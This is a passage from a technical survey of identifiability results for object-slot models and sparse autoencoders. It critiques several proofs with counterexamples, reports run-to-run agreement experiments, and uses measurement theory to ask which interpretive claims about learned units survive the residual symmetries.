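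Zheng and colleagues also claim the converse, that the exclusive variables are free of the shared ones. This part doesn't hold under the stated assumptions. Let

$$x_1 = z_1 + z_1^3 + z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_2,$$

so that $z_2$ is shared and $z_1$ is exclusive to $x_1$. A rival model with $\hat z_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $\hat z_2 = z_2$ fits the same data and has the same three dependencies, yet $\hat z_1$ mixes the exclusive variable with the shared one. At this step the published proof treats the two variables as independent, which the theorem does not assume. If the true variables are independent, requiring the same of the learned ones would exclude this rival. Without such a requirement, the result resembles the one for music and jazz: the data determine the shared variable, and the exclusive one only up to an admixture of it.

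The same gap affects the theorem on recovering every hidden variable separately. The theorem requires that each hidden variable be distinguished by which observed variables it affects. A hidden variable can meet this condition by being the only one that affects a particular observation and no other observations. $z_1$ meets it this way here, so the counterexample applies. A stricter condition from earlier work avoids the problem by requiring that each hidden variable be the only one that affects every observation in some set.

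Their experiments suggest that the penalty is useful anyway. They added it to three generative models, trained them on three image collections with known factors, and used two scores to measure how well each model separated the factors. The penalty improved the average score in 16 of the 18 comparisons. A penalty on the hidden variables themselves, which is closer to what an SAE uses, improved it in only 6. Each average comes from three training runs, and many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

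## When a trained sparse autoencoder finds the unique dictionary

The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries concern the best possible atoms and the best possible codes. An SAE is an attempt to find them, and it departs from the theorems' problem in several ways. Its encoder computes each code in one pass, usually as

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big),$$

where $W$ is a matrix, $b$ is a shift and $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Its codes are usually non-negative. The designer has to guess how many atoms there are and how many are active at once. Finally, gradient descent may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Any of these can keep a trained SAE from the unique dictionary even when the activations have one.

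### What a one-pass encoder can compute

The encoder can fail to recover a code even when that code is unique, as the three colours at 120 degrees to each other show. If at most two colours are present and their strengths are non-negative, every activation has exactly one code, because the three pairs of colours divide the plane into three sectors. Red and green at strength 1 are therefore recoverable in principle, but the toy model's ReLU readout returns each at half strength. No other $W$ and $b$ would give exact codes for every pair. To read red correctly when either green or blue is also present, red's row of $W$ must be perpendicular to both green and blue, and the only such vector in the plane is zero.

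More dimensions reduce the interference but don't remove it. Suppose 40 out of 4,096 atoms, with random directions in 768 dimensions, are active at equal strength. If each row of $W$ is the matching atom, each readout has interference of about $\sqrt{40/768} = 0.23$ times that strength. About nine of the absent atoms would then have readouts above 0.7 times that strength in absolute value, so the encoder can select an absent atom over one that is present but weak.

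Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adopt a remedy that Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010, which is to run the encoder several times:

$$z^{(i)} = \sigma\big(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0.$$

The learned matrix $S$ corrects each readout for the atoms found in the previous step. In the colour example, let $\sigma$ be ReLU and let $S$ have zeros on the diagonal and $\tfrac12$ elsewhere. The readouts of red and green then rise through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, reaching 0.97 after five steps, while blue stays at zero.

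### Features that almost never overlap

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study when the best SAE recovers the true features. In their model, each feature is independently absent with probability $S$ (a number here, not the matrix above) and otherwise has a positive strength. The SAE uses one matrix for both encoding and decoding, has no bias, and minimises only reconstruction error. Their first theorem shows that if the overlapping feature directions form opposite pairs or polygons, an SAE that has learned exactly these directions is optimal, although its codes can still be wrong.

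In one of their examples, three features have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$, which the SAE encodes as $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The strongest feature has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2 and the third is missing. This happens because the second and third features point in opposite directions and partly cancel in the activation itself. The encoder can't distinguish the original strengths from 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which give the same activation. The reconstruction is perfect, but the squared error in the features is $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$.

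In the other example, the three colours have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns $(0.3, 0, 0)$. Part of this error again comes from cancellation. Adding the same amount of every colour leaves the activation unchanged, so the sparsest non-negative code is $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$. The rest of the error comes from the encoder, and a better encoder could avoid it.

Cui and colleagues then prove that, as $S$ approaches 1, the true directions are optimal and the codes correct, provided no two directions have a positive inner product. This is because almost every non-empty input then contains only one feature, so no other feature can interfere with it. The sparsity required is extreme. If at most 5% of non-empty inputs are to contain two or more features, the average input can contain only about 0.1 features, whereas language-model SAEs often keep dozens of atoms active. The condition on inner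 products is also restrictive, because at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy it. In 768 dimensions, the limit is 1,536 features, which is fewer than the number of atoms in most SAEs.

They also claim that the optimum is unique when the SAE has exactly as many units as there are features. With ReLU, this claim needs a further condition. Suppose the four features are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which satisfy the assumptions. An SAE with these directions reconstructs every activation exactly, but so does one with all four directions turned by 45 degrees, however sparse the features are. In the turned version, the first feature activates two units at 0.71 each. A penalty on the total strength of the code would exclude the turned version, because its code totals 1.41 instead of 1, but reconstruction error alone can't. The same construction works for any ReLU SAE with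 at least $2d$ units.

### A training method with a recovery proof

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows several features per input and proves a result about training as well as about the optimum. In its model, an activation combines at most $s$ features with non-negative weights, where $s$ stays fixed as the number of features $n$ grows. The feature directions are nearly perpendicular, and each feature is reasonably strong on average when it occurs. Any two features must also occur together so rarely that, among the inputs that contain one, the share that also contain the other is far below $1/\sqrt n$.

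Under these conditions, the data approximately determine the feature directions even when $n$ is unknown. The residual symmetry includes order and scale, as well as *feature splitting*, in which a rival dictionary replaces one feature with several whose positive combination recovers the original. For example, a rival might have separate atoms for two kinds of French text where the true dictionary has a single atom for all French text.

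The limit on co-occurrence is hard to satisfy in language. For 65,536 features, the limit of $1/\sqrt n$ is 1/256, but every input about jazz is also about music. In simulations with 256 features, the share of features that training recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit of 1/16.

The training method, *bias adaptation*, controls how often each unit activates. It measures the fraction of inputs that activate the unit, lowers the unit's bias if that fraction is above a target, and raises the bias if the unit almost never activates. The grouped version gives each group of units its own target, such as 0.1 or 0.05, so that some units can learn common features and others rare ones.

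Chen and colleagues prove recovery for a simplified version with one group and a fixed bias. They assume that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors and that features occur about equally often. They also scale down the SAE's output until the units no longer affect each other's training. If the SAE is wide enough, with high probability every feature has at least one unit whose direction converges to it within a fixed number of steps.

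The necessary width in this proof is roughly

$$M \geq n \left(\frac1p\right)^{1/h^2},$$

where $p$ is the target frequency and $h$ measures how strong a feature is when it occurs. With three equally strong features per input, $h^2 = \tfrac13$, so a target of 0.01 requires a million units per feature. Their simulations needed at most three units per feature, because in ordinary training a unit that has learned a feature removes it from the error that trains the others. The proof leaves out this benefit.

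Another limitation is that the theorem guarantees a matching unit for every feature, whereas an interpreter starts from a unit and wants to know whether it matches a feature. If only one unit in a million has to match, the theorem gives almost no evidence that a unit chosen for its interesting activations does.

On activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the grouped method gave more consistent units across random seeds than TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of each code. An SAE with an ordinary penalty on code strength was more consistent than the grouped method in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the most distinctive 0.3% (about 200) or 0.05% (about 33) of roughly 66,000 units, so they don't measure the consistency of a typical unit.

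### The wrong number of active atoms

The proof also limits the target frequency, which must satisfy

$$\frac1n \ll p \ll \min\left(n^{-(1+h_*^2)/2},\; \frac dn\right),$$

where $h_*$ depends on how the strengths vary. In a simulation with 128 features, three per input, the range was roughly 0.008 to 0.04 in the higher-dimensional cases, and each feature occurred on 0.023 of the inputs. Units with a much higher target respond to inputs without their feature, and units with a much lower one receive too little training signal.

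The same problem arises in a TopK SAE when its designer chooses $k$. Suppose the true dictionary has two perpendicular atoms, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and there are three equally common inputs: $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$. If $k = 1$, the true dictionary reconstructs the single atoms perfectly but loses half of the combined input, for an average squared error of 0.333. Keeping $a_2$ and rotating $a_1$ towards it by 32 degrees, so that the rotated atom approximates both $a_1$ and $a_1 + a_2$, reduces the average error to 0.127, the lowest possible with two atoms and $k = 1$.

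The true dictionary is therefore not optimal, and better training would move the SAE further from it. Turning $a_2$ towards $a_1$ works equally well, so two perfectly trained runs could also learn different dictionaries. The mixing is weaker when $a_1$ and $a_2$ occur together less often. If $a_1$ occurs alone a fraction $p$ of the time and with $a_2$ a fraction $q$ of the time, and one atom represents both cases, the best angle $\theta$ between that atom and $a_1$ satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. With $q = p/10$, the atom turns by about 6 degrees.

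Too large a $k$ causes a different failure. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ never occur together but $k = 2$, then atoms along $a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2$ and $a_2 - \tfrac12 a_1$ are as good as the true ones, since

$$a_1 = \tfrac43\left(a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2\right) + \tfrac23\left(a_2 - \tfrac12 a_1\right),$$

and similarly for $a_2$. Both weights are positive and the reconstruction is exact. Too small a $k$ pulls atoms towards the features they occur with, whereas too large a $k$ leaves their directions undetermined.

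Comparing reconstruction errors at a fixed $k$ can't reveal the first problem, because the mixed dictionary has the lower error. There may also be no single correct $k$, since a TopK SAE uses the same number of atoms for a one-word answer as for a dense paragraph of code.

### What the objective favours without a sparse generator

All of these results assume that the activations came from sparse features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, drops the assumption and asks what any optimal dictionary must look like. The objective is the average of

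$$\|x - Az - b\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

with unit atoms and non-negative codes. The codes are the best possible ones, so the encoder plays no role.

The main result constrains pairs of atoms. Let $\theta$ be the angle between atoms 1 and 2, and let $\mu$ be atom 2's average strength over all inputs. Let $m$ and $M$ be its smallest and largest strengths on the inputs where atom 1 is inactive. If atom 2 is sometimes inactive, a dictionary can be a local optimum only if

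$$1 - \frac{M}{\mu} \;\leq\; \cos\theta \;\leq\; 1 - \frac{m}{\mu}.$$

Independent sparse atoms easily satisfy the condition. When atom 1 is inactive, atom 2 is sometimes inactive too, so $m = 0$, and sometimes more than twice as strong as its average, so the left side is below $-1$ and every angle is allowed.

Now let atom 1 be music and atom 2 be jazz. Jazz is never active without music, so $m = M = 0$ and the condition becomes $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the two atoms would have to point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a general music atom together with a separate jazz atom that is active only when music is. The penalty increases with total strength. If the two directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the pair has a total strength of 2, while one atom for their sum has a strength of only 1.41.

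Feature absorption satisfies the condition by making the music atom inactive on jazz, and feature splitting does so by replacing music with separate atoms for jazz, opera and so on. Exact reconstruction alone leaves the child's direction undetermined, as the algebra of parents and children showed earlier. With the strength penalty added, a wrong answer scores better on the objective than the right one. So even if a language model contained a music direction and a jazz direction related in this way, perfect training wouldn't recover them.

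A similar condition applies to features that the dictionary is too small to include, because a general atom may contain traces of these more specific features. If a dictionary has an atom for dogs but none for labradors, part of the labrador direction ends up in the dog atom, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model.

Whenever an input uses two different atoms, adding an atom that points straight at the input would represent it with a lower loss. Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, there is an optimum in which each input uses one atom, shared only with inputs in the same direction from $b$. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't select the true dictionary's size, and a larger SAE may split features that function as single units in the network.

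The conditions can also explain why some atoms in trained SAEs come in pairs that point in opposite directions. When a quantity varies along a single direction and is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the optimal dictionary represents it with such a pair. These pairs can result from requiring codes to be non-negative, so they are poor evidence that the network has two opposing concepts.

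Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on the language model GPT2-small and found no violations among 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French text or code, and most of them were hierarchical. The check helps detect data that an SAE doesn't suit. Passing it is weak evidence for individual atoms, because a pair of sparse atoms passes at almost any angle unless one depends strictly on the other. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, and Dorrell derives it for the strength penalty, not for TopK.

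### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues also avoid assuming a true dictionary, and instead ask when two training runs agree. They call an SAE *nearly identifiable* if any two runs have atoms within $\epsilon_D$ and codes within $\epsilon_z$ of each other, after reordering and changes of sign. This is statistical identifiability. Atoms and codes both matter to an interpreter, because the atoms determine what a unit does when they edit the activation, and the codes determine which inputs they look at to name it.

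Their impossibility theorem shows that agreement on the atoms isn't enough. For any $k \geq 2$, they construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has a rival with the same reconstruction but different active atoms on some inputs. The case $k = 2$ needs only the atoms

$$(1,0), \quad (0,1), \quad \frac{(1, \tfrac12)}{1.118}, \quad \frac{(\tfrac12, 1)}{1.118}.$$

The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two atoms and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Two SAEs could have exactly these atoms and still never activate the same atom.

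The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist. In the general construction, all the atoms lie in a $k$-dimensional space. With $k = 40$, this dictionary could represent only a 40-dimensional part of a 768-dimensional activation space, so an SAE trained on varied activations is unlikely to learn it. The paper's abstract goes further and describes the theory as showing that SAEs are highly unstable, but for trained SAEs that claim has to rest on experiments.

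To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues use restricted isometry, but they require it only for combinations of atoms that occur. Take the supports of any two inputs and let $U$ be their union. The dictionary satisfies *approximate restricted isometry* at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \leq \|Av\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|v\|^2$$

for every code $v$ supported on $U$. This avoids checking every possible set of atoms, at the price of a guarantee that holds only for the distribution of inputs in question. A French text might combine atoms that never occurred together in English.

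They use the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in $U$ to measure the condition and to penalise violations of it in training. Their score is the average of $(\lambda_i - 1)^2$, which is zero when the atoms are perpendicular. $\delta$ is defined by the worst case, so a low average doesn't guarantee a small $\delta$. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the score is about 0.10, but the eigenvalues range from about 0.46 to 1.75, so $\delta$ is about 0.75.

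### How small the error must be

Two SAEs are nearly identifiable if both satisfy approximate restricted isometry with $\delta < 1$, their supports and codes are varied enough, and their reconstruction errors are small enough (Theorem 3.6). As the errors go to zero with everything else fixed, the differences between the two SAEs' atoms and between their codes also go to zero.

The proof is an approximate version of the intersection argument for exact dictionaries. If $k$ inputs share one support in the first SAE and one in the second, the two supports must span nearly the same subspace, because both SAEs reconstruct these inputs well. If two supports in the first SAE have exactly one atom in common, the matching supports in the second must too, and the two shared atoms point in nearly the same direction. Once the atoms match, restricted isometry implies that the codes match too.

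The allowed error is explicit. If $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between an activation and its reconstruction, the proof requires

$$\epsilon \leq \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha + 2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes on each support are. It is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of a matrix of $k$ codes with that support.

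In the experiments, $k = 40$ and every activation has length 1. In the most favourable case, where the atoms are perpendicular ($\delta = 0$) and $\zeta = 1$, the largest value possible for codes of length at most 1, the error must be below 0.0066 for the theorem to apply. The best SAE on real language-model activations has a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.38, about 58 times the limit. At that distance, the theorem's formula would allow matched atoms to differ by up to 29, which is uninformative because two unit vectors can't differ by more than 2.

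A more realistic $\delta$ of 0.75 lowers the limit to about $0.001\,\zeta$, and $\zeta$ can be extremely small. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak, because the $k$ codes have to share a support in the second SAE as well as in the first. They now assume that the codes on each support fill a region of positive volume, and divide this region among all the supports the second SAE might use. With 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$, there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ possible supports, and the value of $\zeta$ that the repaired lemma guarantees is below $10^{-3900}$. Actual codes may be far more varied than this value implies, but the proof can't establish that they are.

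The theorem shows which properties help and what happens in the limit. Whether runs agree at the error levels of current SAEs has to be tested empirically. The points above do not refute the theorem or show that real SAEs disagree.

### Agreement between runs

Nelson and colleagues started with a standard TopK SAE and added one change at a time. AbsTopK keeps the 40 entries with the largest absolute value, so codes can be negative. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds the penalty for approximate restricted isometry, and iSAE-ME adds the five-step encoder. All versions have 4,096 atoms for 768-dimensional activations. The researchers trained each version with several seeds and matched atoms between each pair of runs.

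The tables report the mean squared error, the isometry score and the average cosine between matched atoms. *Overlap* is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. *Distance* is the difference between the codes relative to their average length. The columns marked OMP show results with the trained encoder replaced by orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method that picks atoms one by one.

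For the synthetic data, Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 true atoms, either independently or in clusters, and combined 40 of them to make each activation, without adding noise.

| Synthetic data | Error | Isometry score | Atom cosine | Overlap | Overlap, OMP | Distance | Distance, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.882 | 0.786 |
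| Independent: AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.557 | 0.176 |
| Independent: iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.558 | 0.177 |
| Independent: iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Clustered: TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.840 | 0.758 |
| Clustered: AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.637 | 0.427 |
| Clustered: iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.526 | 0.389 |
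| Clustered: iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.219 | 0.215 |

The rise in overlap from 0.113 to 0.997 is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage. The true codes are Gaussian, so about half of the active coefficients are negative. A TopK SAE can only use positive coefficients, so it would need separate atoms for $a$ and $-a$. It would need 8,192 atoms to represent this dictionary, but it has only 4,096. A fair test of TopK would use non-negative true codes.

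The comparison between iSAE and iSAE-ME doesn't have this problem, and the five-step encoder raises the overlap there from 0.487 to 0.997. The OMP columns support the same explanation. OMP reaches an overlap of 0.914 on the AbsTopK dictionaries, so the atoms were mostly stable and the one-pass encoder was failing to find the right codes. The scores compare runs with each other, not with the true atoms, but such close agreement at an error of 0.001 would be surprising if the runs hadn't found the true atoms. The typical distance is 0.03, well above the theorem's limit of 0.0066, so recovery can succeed where the theorem doesn't apply.

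The real activations come from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, a vision network.

| Real activations | Error | Isometry score | Atom cosine | Overlap | Overlap, OMP | Distance | Distance, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| Pythia: AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 | 0.292 |
| Pythia: iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 | 0.273 |
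| Pythia: iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 | 0.316 |
| DINOv2: TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.442 | 0.576 |
| DINOv2: AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.462 |
| DINOv2: iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.449 |
| DINOv2: iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.451 | 0.494 |

Here the five-step encoder has the lowest error and the lowest overlap. On Pythia, its overlap of 0.375 means that two runs share about 22 of their 40 active atoms, compared with about 31 for AbsTopK. On DINOv2, the lower a model's error, the less its runs overlap. A better encoder evidently finds better reconstructions, but they differ from run to run.

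The isometry penalty has mixed effects. On Pythia it improves the score from 0.183 to 0.114 and raises the overlap under OMP, but lowers the overlap of the SAE's own codes from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2 that overlap rises from 0.524 to 0.585. Most of the gain over TopK on Pythia therefore comes from allowing negative codes. This gain is not evidence that the true codes are signed, because AbsTopK reconstructs the real activations slightly worse than TopK, whereas it did much better on the signed synthetic data.

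Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimisation, and mention that the SAEs may also be too small. A third possibility is that the activations have no unique sparse dictionary. The synthetic data had one by construction, and the five-step encoder found it almost perfectly with the same number of atoms and the same $k$. The encoder may have failed on real activations because training is harder there, because $k = 40$ is wrong, or because the sparse linear model doesn't fit, and these results don't show which.

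Tests of usefulness don't reveal the instability either. On a benchmark that checks whether a few atoms are enough to detect known concepts in Pythia's activations, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909, although their overlaps ranged from 0.375 to 0.631.

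## What the proofs leave undetermined, and which readings survive

Even if a network met every assumption of its theorem and training reached a perfect fit, its units would match the hidden variables only up to the residual symmetry. Someone interpreting the units would still have to work out which statements about them the symmetry allows. For example, the slot theorems support the claim "this slot represents the cup" but not "the second number in this slot is the cup's colour".

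### The two families side by side

The table compares the typical slot theorem with the typical dictionary theorem.

| | Object slots | Sparse dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Nonlinear and one-to-one; different objects interact less than the parts of one object do, or not at all | Linear; any small set of atoms is linearly independent |
| Distribution of hidden variables | Any dependence between objects; every combination of properties possible, or at least a connected range of them | Few atoms active at once; enough different combinations and strengths |
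| Size of the learned model | Exactly as many latent numbers as the scene has | Usually as many atoms as the true dictionary, with the same limit on active ones |
| Ground truth | Properties of the objects behind the pixels | Sparse code behind the activations |
| Residual symmetry | Order of the slots; any smooth invertible function within each slot | Order of the atoms; scale and sign of each atom |

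A few results are atypical. The probabilistic slot theorem of Kori and colleagues constrains the distribution of the slots instead of the interaction between objects, and leaves only an affine map undetermined. Peng and colleagues let the rival dictionary have a different size, within limits. Because they require unit-length atoms and non-negative codes, only the order of the atoms is undetermined.

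A theorem in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) explains why the last row of the table differs so much between the columns. For one-to-one generators, a transformation of the hidden variables belongs to the residual symmetry exactly when it turns a permitted generator into another permitted generator and a permitted distribution into another permitted distribution.

Recoding the contents of a slot passes both checks, because each pixel still depends on one slot and every combination of values is still possible. Cubing the strength of a dictionary atom keeps the code sparse, since zeros remain zeros, but makes the generator nonlinear. Rotating the codes of two atoms keeps the generator linear, but an input that used $k$ atoms, including only one of these two, would now need $k+1$. Linearity and sparsity exclude different transformations, and together they leave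 only reordering and rescaling. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is one-to-one only on sparse codes, so Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem doesn't cover it as stated, but the same two checks apply.

Some of the remaining freedom depends on convention. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that factor analysis and linear ICA have the same equation, but only ICA leaves the scale of its sources undetermined. Factor analysis fixes the sources' distribution as a standard Gaussian, and rescaling a source would change that distribution. Requiring atoms to have unit length similarly fixes their scale.

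### A rule from measurement theory

Psychologists faced this problem before anyone trained a neural network. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded to a British committee's seven-year debate over whether human sensation could be measured. He proposed classifying scales by the transformations that preserve them, and allowing only statistics that those transformations leave unchanged. His four types of scale have rough counterparts among learned units.

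| Scale | Permitted transformations | Stevens's example | Learned counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers of football players | Index of a slot or an atom |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Contents of a slot with a single number, apart from their direction |
| Interval | $ax + b$ | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Contents of a slot in the theorem of Kori and colleagues |
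| Ratio | $ax$ | Length and weight | Strength of an atom |

A typical slot holds several numbers and is determined only up to an arbitrary smooth recoding, so it fits none of these rows. Its contents have no order that the recoding could preserve, although similar objects still get similar codes.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned Stevens's test for statistics into a definition for statements: a numerical statement is *meaningful* if and only if its truth value stays the same under every permitted transformation. Suppose the maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and is 110 today. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit, but 1.15 in Celsius, where the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3. The statement that today is 10% hotter is therefore meaningless. The ratio between two temperature *differences* is the same on both scales, so a statement about that ratio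 is meaningful.

The definition implies that a theorem supports a claim about a learned unit only if the claim stays true under every transformation in the residual symmetry. Two models related by such a transformation fit the data equally well, so even a perfect fit gives no grounds for a claim that is true of one model and false of the other.

A claim that fails the rule may still be true. In a particular network, the second number in a slot may well be the cup's colour, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the theorem. Passing the rule isn't always enough to make a claim meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes allow that their definition may be necessary but not sufficient.

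If two quantities lie on exact ratio scales, it is meaningful to call them proportional. For a trained network, it is more realistic to assume that the scales are only approximately unique. If each scale is unique only to within a small error, exact proportionality is no longer meaningful, but proportionality to within a suitable tolerance still is. "Twice as strong" should then become "about twice as strong", with a tolerance that depends on how closely the theorem determines the unit.

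The same rule appears in research on generative models. Xi and Bloem-Reddy apply it to *tasks*, meaning anything computed from the hidden variables, such as a test for causal relations between them. A task is identifiable if all models that fit equally well give the same output. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) uses this definition to compare two cases. In probabilistic principal component analysis, which has a linear decoder, the residual symmetry consists of rotations, so the distance between two codes is the same in every model. In a general deep model, the residual symmetry includes every smooth invertible map, so distances between codes can differ between models.

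### Claims about slots

Suppose a slot contains an object's position $p$ and colour $c$, each as one number. Another model stores the same object as

$$(u, v) = (p + c,\; p - c),$$

and its decoder computes $p = (u+v)/2$ and $c = (u-v)/2$ before drawing the object. Both models produce identical images, and in both, each pixel depends on one slot. An object with $p = 3$ and $c = 1$ has the code $(4, 2)$. Raising the first number by 2 gives $(6, 2)$, which decodes to $p = 4$ and $c = 2$, so the object moves and changes colour at the same time. "Coordinate 2 is colour" is true in the original model and false in the recoded one, and the slot theorem can't support it.

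The claim "this slot carries all of this object's properties and no other object's" survives, because $(u, v)$ determines $(p, c)$ and nothing else. Brady and colleagues aim for exactly this and leave the recovery of single attributes to future work.

In the example, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount still changes the colour alone. With a nonlinear recoding, there may be no fixed direction that changes a given property alone. Suppose the slot contains $(p,\; c + p^2)$. Moving the object from 0 to 1 at a fixed colour adds $(1, 1)$ to the code, and moving it from 1 to 2 adds $(1, 3)$, so no single direction in the slot corresponds to moving right. A linear formula can't recover the colour exactly, although the nonlinear formula $v - u^2$ can. The theorem therefore supports the claim that colour is a function of the slot, but not that this function is linear.

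Comparing slots by distance has the same problem. If three objects are at positions 0, 1 and 1.9, the middle one is nearer to the object at 1.9. But if each slot stores $p^3$, the codes are 0, 1 and 6.86, and the middle one is nearer to the object at 0. Clustering slots or looking up the most similar one therefore relies on distances that the theorem doesn't guarantee. Measuring the distance between decoded images avoids the problem, since all perfectly fitted models decode to the same images.

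Similar codes in different slots are also weak evidence that two objects are alike, because the theorem allows each slot its own recoding. One slot could store colour as $c$ and another as $-c$. Many architectures use the same decoder for every slot, which may well make such comparisons valid, but the theorem alone doesn't establish that.

Some uses of a slot need less than others. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat a learned representation as a measurement of hidden causal variables, building on statistical work on measurement models. They call it *causally valid* for a calculation $g$ if replacing the true variables $Z$ with the measurements $\hat Z$ leaves the result unchanged:

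$$g(Z) = g(\hat Z).$$

A representation can be valid for one calculation and invalid for another. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a treatment affects an outcome may have to control for an object that influences both. Any invertible recoding of the object's true properties will do, even one that mixes position and colour within the object's slot, because grouping cases by the slot's contents gives the same groups as using the true properties.

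Recoding does matter if the slot measures the *outcome*. If a treatment moves a ball from position 1 to position 2, the effect is 1, but a slot that stores $p^3$ goes from 1 to 8, so the effect appears to be 7. Estimating the size of the effect requires direct measurements of position or some other information that fixes the scale. Yao and colleagues mention that invertible recoding does not change mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A slot theorem could therefore support a claim about how closely the treatment and the ball's state are related, but not about how far the ball moves.

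### Claims about atoms

Sparse dictionaries allow more detailed claims because their residual symmetry is smaller. Suppose the theorem leaves the order, scale and sign of the atoms open, so that we can multiply all of an atom's strengths by any non-zero number and divide the atom by the same number. Zero strengths stay at zero, so the reading "this atom is active on this text" survives, as does the line along which the atom points.

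The proofs determine an atom's strength only up to a scale factor. If an atom has strength 6 on one text and 3 on another, it is twice as strong on the first text in every equivalent model, but "the atom's strength exceeds 5" has no meaning until someone fixes the atom's length. When the sign is also undetermined, as in SAEs that allow negative codes, we can still say that an atom's strength has opposite signs on formal and informal text, but not which sign is positive.

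The strengths of two different atoms can't always be compared directly, because one atom's strength can be halved and its length doubled while the other atom stays the same. "Atom 5 is stronger than atom 9 on this input" may therefore be true in one model and false in another. The product of strength and atom, $z_i d_i$, is the same in both models, so one can instead compare the lengths of the vectors that the two atoms add to the activation. If the atoms have unit length, these lengths equal the sizes of the strengths, so the usual comparison of SAE strengths is legitimate.

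An atom's number in its dictionary is only a label, so atom 4,017 in one training run has no connection with atom 4,017 in another. A finding about an atom carries over to another dictionary only after someone has matched it to an atom there by direction or by activity.

Fewer readings survive when one atom is active only if another is. In the earlier example of music and jazz, the rewritten code raised the strength of music from 2 to 2.5 on a text with jazz. On a text without jazz it would stay at 2, so two texts that are equally musical in the original code would differ in the rewritten one. Editing also becomes unreliable, because adding the rewritten jazz atom, $a_j - 0.5\,a_i$, to an activation removes some music.

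Only the pattern of when each atom is active survives for both parents and children, so Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem for such data guarantees only this pattern. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently good dictionary contains an atom that is active, above some threshold, on nearly the same inputs as each sufficiently common parent or child. Naming these atoms after the inputs that activate them relies on this guaranteed pattern, but ranking texts by the strength of a parent atom or editing activations along a child's direction relies on properties the theorem doesn't guarantee.

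### Why recovery doesn't supply a name

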